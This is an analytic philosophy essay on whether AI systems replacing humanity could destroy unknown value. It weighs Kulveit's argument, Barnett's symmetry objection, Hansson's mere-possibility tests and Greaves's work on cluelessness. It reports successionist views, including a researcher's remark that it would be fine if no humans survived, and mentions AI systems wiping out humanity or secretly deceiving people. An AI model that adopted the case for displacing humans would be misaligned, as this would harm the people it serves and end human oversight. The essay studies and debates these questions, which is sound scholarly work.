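# The symmetry objection to unknown-value arguments against AI succession

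## The argument that replacing humanity could destroy value we do not understand

In AI succession, AI systems, called successors, replace humanity as the beings who exist in large numbers and shape the future. This could result from a deliberate decision or from many small steps that nobody intended to lead there. The alternative is a human-led future, in which humans survive and keep the main say over what happens.

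Some prominent technologists welcome AI succession. One argument against it, the unknown-value argument, is that humans understand consciousness and value poorly, so replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy things that make a future better but that nobody has yet identified. Matthew Barnett has pressed the symmetry objection, which is that the same ignorance counts equally against refusing to create the successors.

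### Who has welcomed AI succession

The idea is much older than today's AI industry. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented future machines as humanity's artificial offspring. In a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he forecast robots that would reason like humans by the 2030s. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. Moravec pictured a gentle transition in which taxes on robot-run companies would fund a lifelong pension for everybody, and human voters would make sure the machines never got the vote.

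Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or consensus steers humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

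That is a prediction, and Sutton granted that the outcome could be good or bad. Sutton's reasons for welcoming it are separate. Humanity has tried for thousands of years to understand its own mind, and building one would mean that it had succeeded. The universe would also move from an age of things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to an age of designed things that can design others. Sutton also thinks the world is "pretty bad" now and so has less to fear from change. Sutton thought we could choose whether to regard the machines as our children or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship does little to settle whether we should welcome them, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. The abstract of Sutton's February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, still recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

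Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise the view. He uses "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us, and in September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York. According to a reporter's account of the event in Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, perhaps not the best torch available. He asked why we should not let AI spread the flame further if it could, and if it could have kinds of experience and moral value that humans cannot dream of. A researcher from a major AI company went further over drinks, saying it would be fine if no humans survived, because the AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

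It is hard to say how many people hold this view. Vox's reporter denied that it is fringe and pointed to guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a private event, but attendance at one event is weak evidence of agreement. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, called the position niche but granted that it has influential believers. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun listed belief in a worthy successor as one of several motives of the people building frontier AI. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, noted that many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement.

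Émile Torres, a critic of both succession and merging with machines, distinguishes the two in another article, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). People who hope to upload their minds or enhance their bodies want future beings to be transformed versions of us, while successionists would let newly built machines displace us. Torres doubts that ordinary humans would last long in either case.

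Succession also differs from letting AI systems govern. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends giving wise AIs most high-stakes decisions, but its proposal leaves room for humans to go on living and to keep nearby resources. The debate over control intensified in late 2026. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reported that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better available outcomes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" in a statement that *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces at length. Humans could lose control of the world and still live in it in large numbers, so any unknown goods that depend on human lives could survive AI governance but not full replacement.

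### Consciousness, and why AI is a hard case

A being is conscious if it has experiences, or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that being. Tasting salt and having a toothache are both experiences. A thermostat reacts to cold, but hardly anyone thinks it feels cold. An observer can see only how something reacts, and has to infer whether it feels anything.

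A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a car wrongs at most its owner. Many philosophers think a moral patient must be conscious, and specifically sentient, meaning able to feel good or bad. Others think that having goals of one's own might be enough. If moral patienthood requires experience, then nothing can go well or badly for anyone in a civilisation of successors without experience, however much it builds.

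Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious largely because they disagree about what in the brain produces consciousness. Functionalists say it is the brain's organisation, meaning how it takes in information, combines it and uses it to guide behaviour. In their view the material is irrelevant, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. In a well-known argument for this view, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person behaves as before and still reports vivid experiences. It would be strange if those experiences had been fading all along without the person noticing.

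Defenders of biological views reply that the organisation is not enough. They think experience depends on something that living brains and bodies do, such as regulating their own chemistry to stay alive, and that a program can model this process without carrying it out. John Searle compared this to a simulated storm, which does not make anyone wet. On this view, the surgeon's chips may preserve every report of experience without preserving the experience itself.

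The evidence does not separate the functionalist and biological views, because humans and some animals, the only cases people are confident about, have both the organisation and the biology. Asking a machine would not settle the question either, since a language model that has learned from human writing will talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any. In his talk, Moravec says that a robot has "a kind of consciousness" if it simulates its next action, foresees a bad result and changes course. Although they agree on every fact about the robot, a functionalist can regard this as a modest first step towards real consciousness, while someone with a biological view will see only planning.

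### Kulveit's sentence and its premises

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) contains the plainest statement of the unknown-value argument. The essay, by the researcher Jan Kulveit, is mostly about why successionist ideas spread. Kulveit argues that they relieve a tension for people who build a technology they believe to be dangerous but want to think of themselves as good. Seeing the replacement of humanity as progress lets them do so. Kulveit acknowledges that this explanation leaves open whether the ideas are true, so an appendix lists counter-arguments, mostly in a sentence or a short paragraph each.

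One of them, a single sentence long, starts from how little anyone grasps of consciousness, meaning and value. Kulveit warns there that to replace humanity is to risk destroying "things we don't understand yet", and perhaps to give up all value with no way of getting it back. The appendix does not develop the point. Written out in steps, it comes to something like this:

1. Humans understand consciousness, meaning and value incompletely.
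2. So humanity may bear unknown goods.
3. Replacing humanity may destroy those goods, because successors may lack them.
4. Nobody could undo the loss.
5. While we understand so little of what is at stake, we should not run the risk of such a loss.
6. So we should not replace humanity, or should not do so yet.

In the sentence itself, Kulveit mentions only the ignorance, the possible destruction and the irreversibility. The idea that humanity contains valuable things nobody has listed comes from a neighbouring entry in the appendix, where Kulveit suggests that what we value in humans may be too subtle for explicit argument, "illegible but real". Step 5 is an addition, and the argument needs it or something like it because the existence of a risk does not settle what to do. Surgeons, parents and explorers are often right to take risks they cannot fully describe.

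The sentence also conflates two losses of different sizes. "All value" would be lost if successors had no experiences and nothing matters without experience. But successors could also be conscious, happy and even better off than we are on most counts, and still lack something valuable in human lives that we do not yet understand. The total loss is more frightening and easier to state, since it depends on a familiar question about machine consciousness, but the partial loss is closer to what the word "unknown" suggests.

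The first premise is the hardest to deny. The dispute between functionalists and their opponents is enough to establish it for consciousness, and moral philosophers are no closer to agreeing about value. The second premise is weaker than it may look. If our list of goods is incomplete, humans may bear some of the missing goods, but it doesn't follow that they do. Nearly every human activity may bear an unknown good in this weak sense, including activities that people give up every day without hesitation. Replacing humanity differs from giving up those activities in its scale and permanence.

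One reason to think the loss would be permanent is that humans would be gone, along with their languages and ways of life. Even if the successors kept good records and could grow humans again, they would need a reason to do it, and beings who lack something valuable will find it hard to notice that it is missing.

### How a good could go unrecognised

Nutrition offers a rough precedent. During the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871, people tried to make artificial milk from the constituents that chemists then recognised, and it failed to nourish infants. Vitamins had not yet been discovered, so the chemists' list was incomplete. Vitamins are good for something else, whereas the argument concerns things that are good in themselves, but replacing humanity could involve the same mistake of preserving only the valuable things we know about.

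Suppose the designers of successors list what makes a human life go well, including pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and build machines that pass every available test for each. Suppose also that human pleasure feels the way it does because humans have living bodies, with hunger, tiredness and a pulse. The machines have an internal state that functions like pleasure, in that it makes them seek things out and they describe it warmly, but they feel little or nothing. The designers would not notice, because the machines passed every test for pleasure.

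The other example applies even if machines can be conscious. Each human exists only once. A friend who dies cannot be restored from a backup, and part of the value of loving someone may come from there being only one of them. This has been true of every human life, so people have had little reason to ask what it contributes. Successors who could copy and restore themselves might have rich experiences and strong attachments and still lack this uniqueness.

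It is reasonable to doubt that this is a good at all, since people may only have learned to dignify a misfortune they could not avoid. That doubt is an example of the ignorance the argument starts from. The examples are also limited, because anything a writer can describe is no longer wholly unknown. They can show how a good might escape notice, but they don't make it likely that a particular one has.

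### What the argument does not assume

Someone can make this argument without believing that AI lacks consciousness. Uncertainty about whether AI is conscious is enough to make the total loss a risk, and the partial loss could occur even if every successor were conscious. Kulveit considers flat denials that AIs could be moral patients "unsound", and expects them to lose support anyway as AIs begin to argue on their own behalf.

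This bears on a common argument for succession. Faggella titled an interview with the astronomer Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, which makes the case depend entirely on whether the successors are conscious. A defender of the unknown-value argument can reply that we do not know whether they would be, and that consciousness would not be enough, because conscious successors might still lack some of what humans have.

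Loyalty to one's own species is a different reason to oppose replacement. A person loyal to humanity wants it to continue because it is their own species, and would still want this after learning that the successors were better in every way. The unknown-value argument would then lose its force. It also does not depend on who makes it. A visitor from another planet, with no attachment to humans, would have the same reason to hesitate before replacing them as humans would have before replacing the visitor's species.

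Kulveit's argument also differs from the claim that humans have a known and special worth. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make that claim in *Human Extinction and AI*, arguing that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them from extinction. Yet they also think that if extinction threatened, it might be useful to envisage a successor able to preserve this value and hand it down. That idea is natural if the value depends on a short list of traits, since something else could have them. Kulveit's worry is that the list leaves something out.

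### "Never" and "not yet"

Step 6 has two endings, which support different policies. The options are to hand over to successors at once ("replace now"), to rule them out for good ("never"), or to keep humans and leave the question open ("wait"). If the unknown-value argument works, it counts against replacing now, but it does not follow that it supports ruling successors out for good.

If people came to understand consciousness and value well enough to see what successors would have and what they would lack, the argument's first premise would no longer be true, and the argument would give no reason against replacement. To conclude that humanity should never be replaced, one must add either that our ignorance is permanent (it is disputed whether anyone can learn if an AI is conscious) or a different kind of reason.

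Kulveit's appendix gives some reasons to say "not yet" to succession and others that come closer to "never". One reason for "not yet" is that, although some future version of humanity may want a handover, humans could first become much wiser, individually and above all collectively. If a wiser humanity chose succession after reflection, that would be very different from sliding into it under competitive pressure. The objections closer to "never" do not depend on what we fail to understand, so a complete science of consciousness would not answer them. One is that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would in practice require force or trickery. Another is that people now living have no right to decide on extinction for all potential future humans and against the wishes of their ancestors. The objection about force would weaken if people freely agreed.

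For "not yet" to be a reasonable answer, waiting must leave the choice open and offer some prospect of learning what we need to know. Someone should also be able to say what would end the wait. Kulveit's condition is that the people deciding should be wiser than we are. Bentham's Bulldog, who takes the opposite side and argues for AI control, says the AIs should be aligned, good at philosophy, open to changing their values, coherent, highly intelligent, and tested on lower-stakes decisions. None of these six conditions is a test for consciousness. That omission is tolerable if the question is who should govern, but much less so if it is who should exist.

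The two writers could thus agree that nobody should hand over to AI today while disagreeing about the right long-term outcome. However, Bentham's Bulldog sees a danger in delay, because steps taken now to prevent a handoff make it less likely that one ever happens. An open-ended delay may therefore become permanent even though nobody argued that it should. Delay can also fail in the opposite way, if AI systems gradually replace humans while humans put off the decision.

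## The objection and its two limbs

### The exchange under Barnett's post

In February 2025 Barnett, who has co-founded an AI startup, published a post called *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*. It appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of them favour delaying advanced AI because they think human extinction would destroy almost all the value of the future. Barnett agreed that a large asteroid strike would do this, since nobody would be left to build anything, but pointed out that AI systems that wiped out humanity could go on to build their own civilisation. The size of the loss would then depend on what that civilisation was worth. Barnett suspected that people who assumed the loss would be vast were favouring their own species.

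One commenter complained that Barnett had shifted the burden of proof. The commenter considered it a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, and wanted wide error bars on the ratio between the two, as well as on whether AIs matter morally at all. Barnett accepted the uncertainty but denied that it favoured humans. Since an AI civilisation could be far less or far more valuable than ours, and we have little information either way, Barnett said the commenter's argument "appears to be entirely symmetric". Barnett recommended suspending judgment until stronger evidence emerges.

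Barnett compared the total worth of two civilisations, whereas Kulveit's argument concerns the part of that worth that nobody has identified. The reply also applies to Kulveit's argument, arguably with more force, because we have even less evidence about goods we cannot name than about those we can.

The critics gave several answers. One critic argued that humans care about many things, that AIs probably won't care about the same things, and that a universe under AI control would therefore be worse by our standards. The critic added that nobody knows exactly what those things are and that the only "pointer" to them is ourselves. This resembles Kulveit's worry about values that are real but hard to put into words, and it gives a reason to treat the two sides differently. If humans embody a standard they cannot write down, that standard would be lost with them.

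Barnett asked whose values the argument meant. One person's values differ from those of the current population as a whole, and both differ from what humans will care about over the whole history of the species. Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether they still sound impartial. The critic answered that shared genes and culture tie us to the next generation of humans much more closely than anything is likely to tie us to AIs. Barnett replied that the AIs would not be arbitrary minds, since people would train them on human data.

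Barnett was also suspected of assuming moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If value depends instead on what we care about, a mind picked at random is unlikely to serve it better than we would. Barnett is not a moral realist, and claimed only to be applying ordinary utilitarianism, which counts well-being or preferences regardless of species.

I think the two sides mean different things by value, and the difference matters especially for unknown goods. If an unknown good is something humans care about, or would care about on reflection, but cannot identify, then humans are the best available evidence about it, and we are not equally ignorant about the two futures. If it is instead something that makes a life go well whoever lives it, then being human gives us no special access to the full list of such goods, and Barnett's claim of symmetry is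 much stronger. A defender of the unknown-value argument can choose the human-centred meaning, but then a visitor from another planet would have no reason of the same kind to hesitate before replacing us.

Barnett had met a version of the human-centred reply a year earlier, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. On 7 February 2024 a commenter called Pivocajs proposed to estimate how good an AI future would be by multiplying its quality by the amount of stuff in it. Pivocajs judged quality by personal values, which included consciousness, variety, sparing any aliens, and "presumably many other things I am not aware of". A random AI would probably score very low by these values. Pivocajs did not think a good future needed humans, and concluded only that we should delay the handover and use the time to pick a good AI.

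In the same thread, Ryan Greenblatt denied that this sort of preference amounts to favouring humans. Greenblatt would be almost equally happy with a society of humans like us and a society of very alien beings who had something like our concepts of pain, altruism and careful moral reasoning, but would consider a society of humans who ultimately cared only about paper clips much worse than either. So someone can reject Barnett's symmetry without favouring humans, provided they have some reason to expect AI successors to lack such concepts.

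### Four unknowns

Either future could contain goods that nobody has identified, and either could contain unidentified disvalue. That makes four unknowns.

| | Unknown goods | Unknown disvalue |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-led future** | Replacing humans may destroy them. This counts against succession. | Keeping humans may prolong it. This counts for succession. |
| **Successors** | Refusing to create successors may forgo them. This counts for succession. | Creating successors may bring it about. This counts against succession. |

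Kulveit's sentence mentions only the unknown goods of humans. The symmetry objection is that our ignorance gives us no more reason to fear destroying those goods than to fear forgoing unknown goods in successors or prolonging unknown disvalue among humans. Ignorance alone is therefore no reason to prefer a human-led future.

The unknown value in successors might be a kind of understanding or joy that requires a mind much larger than a brain, or a mind that can split into many and merge again. The unknown disvalue in human life might be an ordinary practice that gravely harms beings whose interests we overlook. Neither side usually mentions that successors might also have unknown disvalue, such as a form of suffering that no animal can have but that software could undergo at great speed in millions of copies.

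### Hansson's mere possibility arguments

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson worked out a way to handle disputes of this kind in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), which is about nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of single molecules. Critics feared that self-replicating devices might eventually replace the human race, while some enthusiasts hoped that nanotechnology would revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death. Nobody could give a meaningful probability for either outcome. Hansson speaks of "great uncertainty" when people lack more than probabilities, and may not know their options, the possible consequences, or how to value the results. Kulveit's first premise describes that last kind of ignorance.

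A mere possibility argument, in Hansson's sense, draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have a certain consequence. The negative version has three lines: A can lead to B; B should not come about; so we should not do A. The positive version recommends A because it can lead to something good. Without its remark about permanence, Kulveit's sentence fits the negative version:

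- Replacing humanity can destroy unknown human goods.
- Nobody should destroy unknown human goods.
- So nobody should replace humanity.

Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and is about to put it to his head and pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to stop him because the pistol might be loaded, even with no evidence that it is. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they might have toxic effects that nobody discovers for years. The argument for stopping the research is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, while pulling the trigger offers no comparable benefit.

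Anyone can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action or failure to act could provoke a conflict that ends in a war. Hansson warns that people may then consider only the possibilities already brought to their attention, or pick the ones that suit the view they already hold. Hansson proposes two tests to correct for these mistakes, and each produces one limb of the symmetry objection.

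### The forgone-goods limb

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result that the same action might have. Hansson's example is the fear that nanotechnology could produce brain implants for controlling people's behaviour. The same technology might produce implants that let disabled people regain bodily feeling and control of their limbs. The original argument fails if this good result is at least as plausible as the bad one, and at least as urgent to bring about as the bad one is to prevent.

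Applied to AI succession, the test gives the forgone-goods limb:

- Replacing humanity can destroy unknown human goods, so nobody should do it.
- However, it is no less plausible that replacing humanity would bring about unknown successor goods.
- It is at least as urgent to bring about those successor goods as to avoid destroying the human ones.
- So humanity should be replaced.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, for a reason Hansson himself gives, discussed below. The premises can also be disputed. Hansson counts one result as "not less plausible" than another if it is at least as plausible, or if we cannot tell which is more plausible. He includes this plausibility condition so that nobody can use bare possibilities to override evidence about what is likely. Anyone with evidence that successors would lack new goods can therefore reject the plausibility premise. Kulveit's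 point about permanence bears on the urgency premise, since avoiding an irreversible loss may be more urgent than securing a gain.

This limb also assumes that we cannot have the successor goods without removing humans. Creating AI minds and replacing humanity are separate acts, and a world could contain both humans and rich new kinds of mind. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett hopes for a similar future, in which AIs and humans coexist as moral peers and cooperate. If the successor goods could flourish there while humans remained mainly in charge, we could keep humans without forgoing those goods. The limb has force only to the extent that human rule would keep successors few, confined or badly treated, or that humans and successors would compete for the same resources.

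### The human-disvalue limb

To apply the test of alternative causes, we ask whether something just as bad might happen even if we did not take the action. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would open a "nano divide" between people who had it and people who did not. Hansson replies that any useful new technology can create such a divide, including those that would receive the funding if nanotechnology did not. Similar divides already exist in sanitation, food technology and medicine. The fear of a divide is therefore no reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular, because doing so would not prevent one.

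The bad thing that might happen anyway need not be the same one. It only has to be no less plausible and at least as urgent to prevent. That gives the human-disvalue limb:

- Replacing humanity can destroy unknown human goods, so nobody should do it.
- However, it is no less plausible that keeping humans would prolong unknown disvalue.
- It is at least as urgent to prevent that disvalue as to avoid destroying the human goods.
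- So humanity should be replaced.

Under this limb, successors need not be better than humans at their best, as long as they lack whatever is wrong with us. But the limb assumes that replacing humans would end the disvalue. Successors who learned from human writing and grew up in human institutions might inherit our unnoticed wrongs. The disvalue would then exist in both futures and give no reason to choose between them.

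Barnett's remark that people will train future AIs on human data therefore both helps and weakens the symmetry objection. The more successors resemble us, the less likely it is that unknown human goods would disappear with us. But we would also forgo fewer new goods by rejecting succession, and escape less human disvalue by accepting it. The more alien the successors, the larger all these unknowns become and the less evidence we have about them.

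### What success would prove

Hansson qualifies his own schemas in a note. If bringing about the opposite result is exactly as urgent as preventing the original one, the counter-argument shows only that the original argument against the action fails, not that we should take the action. It would support taking the action only if bringing about the opposite result were more urgent.

The symmetry objection can take three forms of increasing strength. The weakest is that Kulveit showed bias by listing one unknown and leaving out others that belong beside it. This is easy to establish from Kulveit's sentence, but the sentence comes from a list of arguments against succession, where nobody would expect balance. Completing the list would fix the problem, and the case against succession might still be the stronger one.

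The middle-strength version of the objection holds that unknown goods and disvalue give no reason to prefer either future. An objector must show that the opposing possibilities are equally weighty, or that nobody can tell which is weightier. Barnett's advice to suspend judgment fits this version. The objection depends heavily on whether being unable to compare two possibilities is the same as finding them equal, which is a question about probability.

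At its strongest, the objection turns the argument round, and our ignorance becomes a reason to favour succession. It may seem that the two limbs together achieve this, since they set two unknowns against Kulveit's one. But that count leaves out the unknown disvalue of successors. Write *a* for the weight of unknown human goods, *b* for unknown human disvalue, *c* for unknown successor goods and *d* for unknown successor disvalue. The unknowns favour successors only if

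*c* − *d* > *a* − *b*.

Kulveit mentions *a*, and the two limbs add *b* and *c*. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* all had the same weight, counting only the first three would appear to favor the objection by two to one, and including *d* would make the count even. An objector who leaves out *d* has made a selection as biased as the one they complain about.

Another of Hansson's examples suggests why bare possibilities are unlikely to favour one option over another. Some enthusiasts supported nanotechnology because it could make it cheap to turn seawater into fresh water. Hansson answers that nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else would achieve this. Without a credible outline of how it would work, the hope is at best a reason to support research in general. Similarly, goods that we cannot yet conceive might come from successors, from humans who have altered their own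 minds, or from humans and AIs living together. The possibility of such goods may be a reason to explore new kinds of mind, but it does not favour replacing humanity over the other ways to get them.

Even a tie would be provisional. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such symmetry arguments on both sides "weak and preliminary" because fuller considerations will make them obsolete, and he suggests treating them as steps towards more robust arguments. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, says that logical possibility without evidence is a poor foundation for policy. He applies this similar standard to the fear that today's well-behaved AI models are secretly deceiving us, but it also counts against relying on the mere possibility that AI successors would be wonderful.

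### Replace now, never or wait

People who suspend judgment about the value of two futures still have to choose between replacing humanity now, never replacing it, and waiting. The objection affects these options differently.

The symmetry objection gives little support to replacing humanity now. If the unknowns cancel, the known considerations remain, and one of them is that replacement could kill everyone alive. Barnett says this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people concerned, and denies only that it would be a loss on the scale of the whole future. This consideration would be much weaker if humanity disappeared without violence, for instance because people gradually stopped having children. But even then, someone would need a positive reason to bring about replacement, and unknowns that cancel do not provide one.

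The objection is most damaging to the view that AI should never succeed humans. Ruling out successors forever means giving up any unknown goods that only they could have, and accepting any unknown disvalue that comes with permanent human rule. Anyone who defends this view on grounds of ignorance alone is counting the unknowns on only one side.

Waiting is harder to assess because it postpones successor goods without necessarily losing them, while any human disvalue continues in the meantime. A commenter in *A reflection on the posts I have written* argued to Barnett that even if AIs matter as much as humans or more, it would make sense to pause and study how to give AIs sociable instincts, reliable ways to detect lies, and a start free from all-out competition with other AIs. These factors could make a successor civilisation much better or worse by anyone's standards.

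Barnett answered that more time does not reliably lead to better results. People might spend it locking their own prejudices into AI systems, and a government would need powers of surveillance and coercion to enforce a pause, which could outlast the pause itself. A pause that delayed medical progress by ten years could also contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people. Barnett conceded that a short pause of known length might bring some benefits if people were guaranteed to use it well and it had no other downsides.

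Most of this reply consists of predictions about medicine and politics, which people can check and dispute. It depends little on the symmetry of our ignorance. In other comments, Barnett withholds strong judgment on whether speeding up AI is good for all sentient beings in the long run, and gives the deciding weight to people now alive, who he thinks would benefit. In the 2026 essay, he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

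Delaying AI is also different from delaying succession. People could in principle keep developing AI for medicine while refusing to hand over the future. In a comment on the essay, Guy Raveh proposed something close to this, which was to speed up tools such as AlphaFold, which has helped biologists, and slow down large language models. Barnett replied in March 2026 that medical progress needs a whole economy to discover, manufacture and deliver new treatments. He expects the largest benefits to come from general-purpose AI agents that can do many human jobs, and thinks the same abilities make those agents dangerous. If he is right, a society that delays succession must either give up much of what AI could do for it or live alongside systems capable of taking its place.

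## When ignorance on both sides cancels

Barnett's claim of symmetry and Hansson's plausibility condition both start from a lack of knowledge. But the unknowns on the two sides cancel only if they also have equal weight, which is a quantitative claim.

### Three meanings of symmetry

People who call the unknowns symmetric may mean evidential symmetry, where we have no more reason to expect one outcome than its opposite. For example, if you know only that a sealed box holds either a black ball or a white one, your evidence favours neither colour.

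They may instead mean that the two options have equal expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of paying £10 has the same expected value as £5 in cash.

Or they may mean that the options are incomparable, so neither is better, but they are not equal either. People sometimes describe a choice between two very different careers this way.

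Evidential symmetry makes expected values equal only if the possible gains and losses balance in size as well as probability. Suppose you win £100 if a ball is white and lose £10 if it is black. If each colour has a probability of one half, the bet has an expected gain of £45. Similarly, someone might have no more reason to expect successors to be better than humans than to expect them to be worse, but think they would be either enormously better or only slightly worse. That person should favour succession. Someone who feared vast suffering in software might start from the same even odds and oppose it.

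### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is the usual way to assign probabilities when evidence is missing. The Oxford philosopher Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), states that if we have no more reason to believe any one of several mutually exclusive possibilities than any other, we should give them all the same credence, or degree of belief. For example, someone who has no idea whether a coin is fair should give heads a credence of one half before the toss, because any other figure would be arbitrary.

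But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves imagines drawing a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten named colours.

The same thing happens with AI succession. If we divide the possibilities into "successors would be better than a human-led future" and "successors would be worse", "better" gets a probability of one half. We could also divide successor futures into good ones, bad ones and empty ones, in which nobody experiences anything. If only the good ones would beat a human-led future, the probability of "better" drops to one third, even though we have learned nothing new.

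This can reverse the verdict. Suppose a human-led future is worth 10, a good successor future 30, an empty one 0 and a bad one −10. With three equal probabilities, the expected value of succession is

(30 + 0 − 10) / 3 ≈ 6.7,

which is less than 10, so we should keep humans. Now start from "better or worse" instead, give each one half, and split the worse half evenly between empty and bad:

½ × 30 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−10) = 12.5.

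That is more than 10, so we should replace them.

Greaves notes that continuous quantities are especially awkward because there is often more than one natural way to measure them. One such quantity is the ratio between the value of an AI civilisation and that of a human one. Suppose the AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth twice as much as ours or half as much. If we set the value of the human civilisation at 1, the AI civilisation has an expected value of (2 + ½) / 2 = 1.25. But if we set the value of the AI civilisation at 1, the human one has an expected value of 1.25, so this seemingly even-handed assumption favours whichever civilisation we don't use as the unit.

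Many philosophers have concluded that we should abandon the principle, but Greaves thinks this goes too far. Doctors need a starting probability to work out how likely it is that a patient who tests positive has a disease, and the standard starting points in statistics rely on a form of indifference. She argues that the paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle. In her view, some restricted version must be true, and we can recognise particular cases where it applies, although nobody yet knows how to state it. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot reason about what to do without it. On either view, someone who applies the principle to AI succession has to explain why it works in that case.

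### Simple and complex cluelessness

The most developed debate about this concerns the distant effects of ordinary actions. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used those effects to attack consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the worry with Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician in Passau who reportedly said that, as a boy, he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

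Greaves explains why even trivial acts have such effects. If I help an old woman across the road, I delay other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child they conceive. Everything that child later does is then partly a result of my helping the woman. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Lenman uses this to argue against consequentialism. Starting the Holocaust also changed who would later exist, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. Since we can tell, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

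The distant effects almost certainly won't balance out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. Some steps cancel, but the expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 800 steps after a million.

According to Greaves, unforeseeable effects do cancel in their contribution to expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. If we give the two stories equal credence, they make no difference to which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because we can act on the effects we can foresee. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism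 and cluelessness*, reaches a similar conclusion more quickly. If we have no idea what the long-term consequences will be, they give us no reason for or against any option, so the choice depends only on the reasons we can see.

Barnett can use the same distinction in the symmetry objection. The objection requires only that the possibility of something nobody has thought of leave the difference in expected value unchanged. Replacement might still be a catastrophe or a triumph because of such a thing, so Barnett need not claim that the goods lost with humanity would match the goods gained with successors.

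However, Greaves thinks other cases are different. In what she calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act would tend to have better long-run consequences, some reasons to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments do not mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do. Greaves denies that any plausible principle requires us to give a claim a credence of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

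Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If Yim is right, ignorance on both sides may not cancel even in the cases that seem simple.

### Which kind succession is

One way to apply Greaves's distinction is to swap the two acts in a story and see if the result is as plausible as the original. "Moving my hand causes a hurricane" and "keeping my hand still causes a hurricane" are equally plausible. But swapping the acts in "replacing humans destroys a good that depends on having a living body" gives "keeping humans destroys a good that depends on having a living body", which makes little sense.

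The nearest counterpart to the unknown-value argument is roughly that keeping humans prevents a good that only software could have. This is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. We know a lot about human lives, including that they contain some goods, whereas nobody has observed a successor. But designers could try many more kinds of mind than evolution has produced on Earth, which is some reason to expect new goods from them. Because the reasons on each side are of different kinds and there is no agreed way to weigh them, AI succession looks like a case of complex cluelessness.

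Some of our ignorance may still be of the simple kind. If we know nothing about a good, including what sort of being could have it, we have no reason to associate it with humans rather than successors, and the swap works. But such a good doesn't support Kulveit's argument, which depends on goods that would disappear with humans, or the forgone-goods limb, which depends on goods that only successors would bring. Once someone suggests why a good might require a human body, or a mind much larger than a brain, the two stories are no longer exact counterparts.

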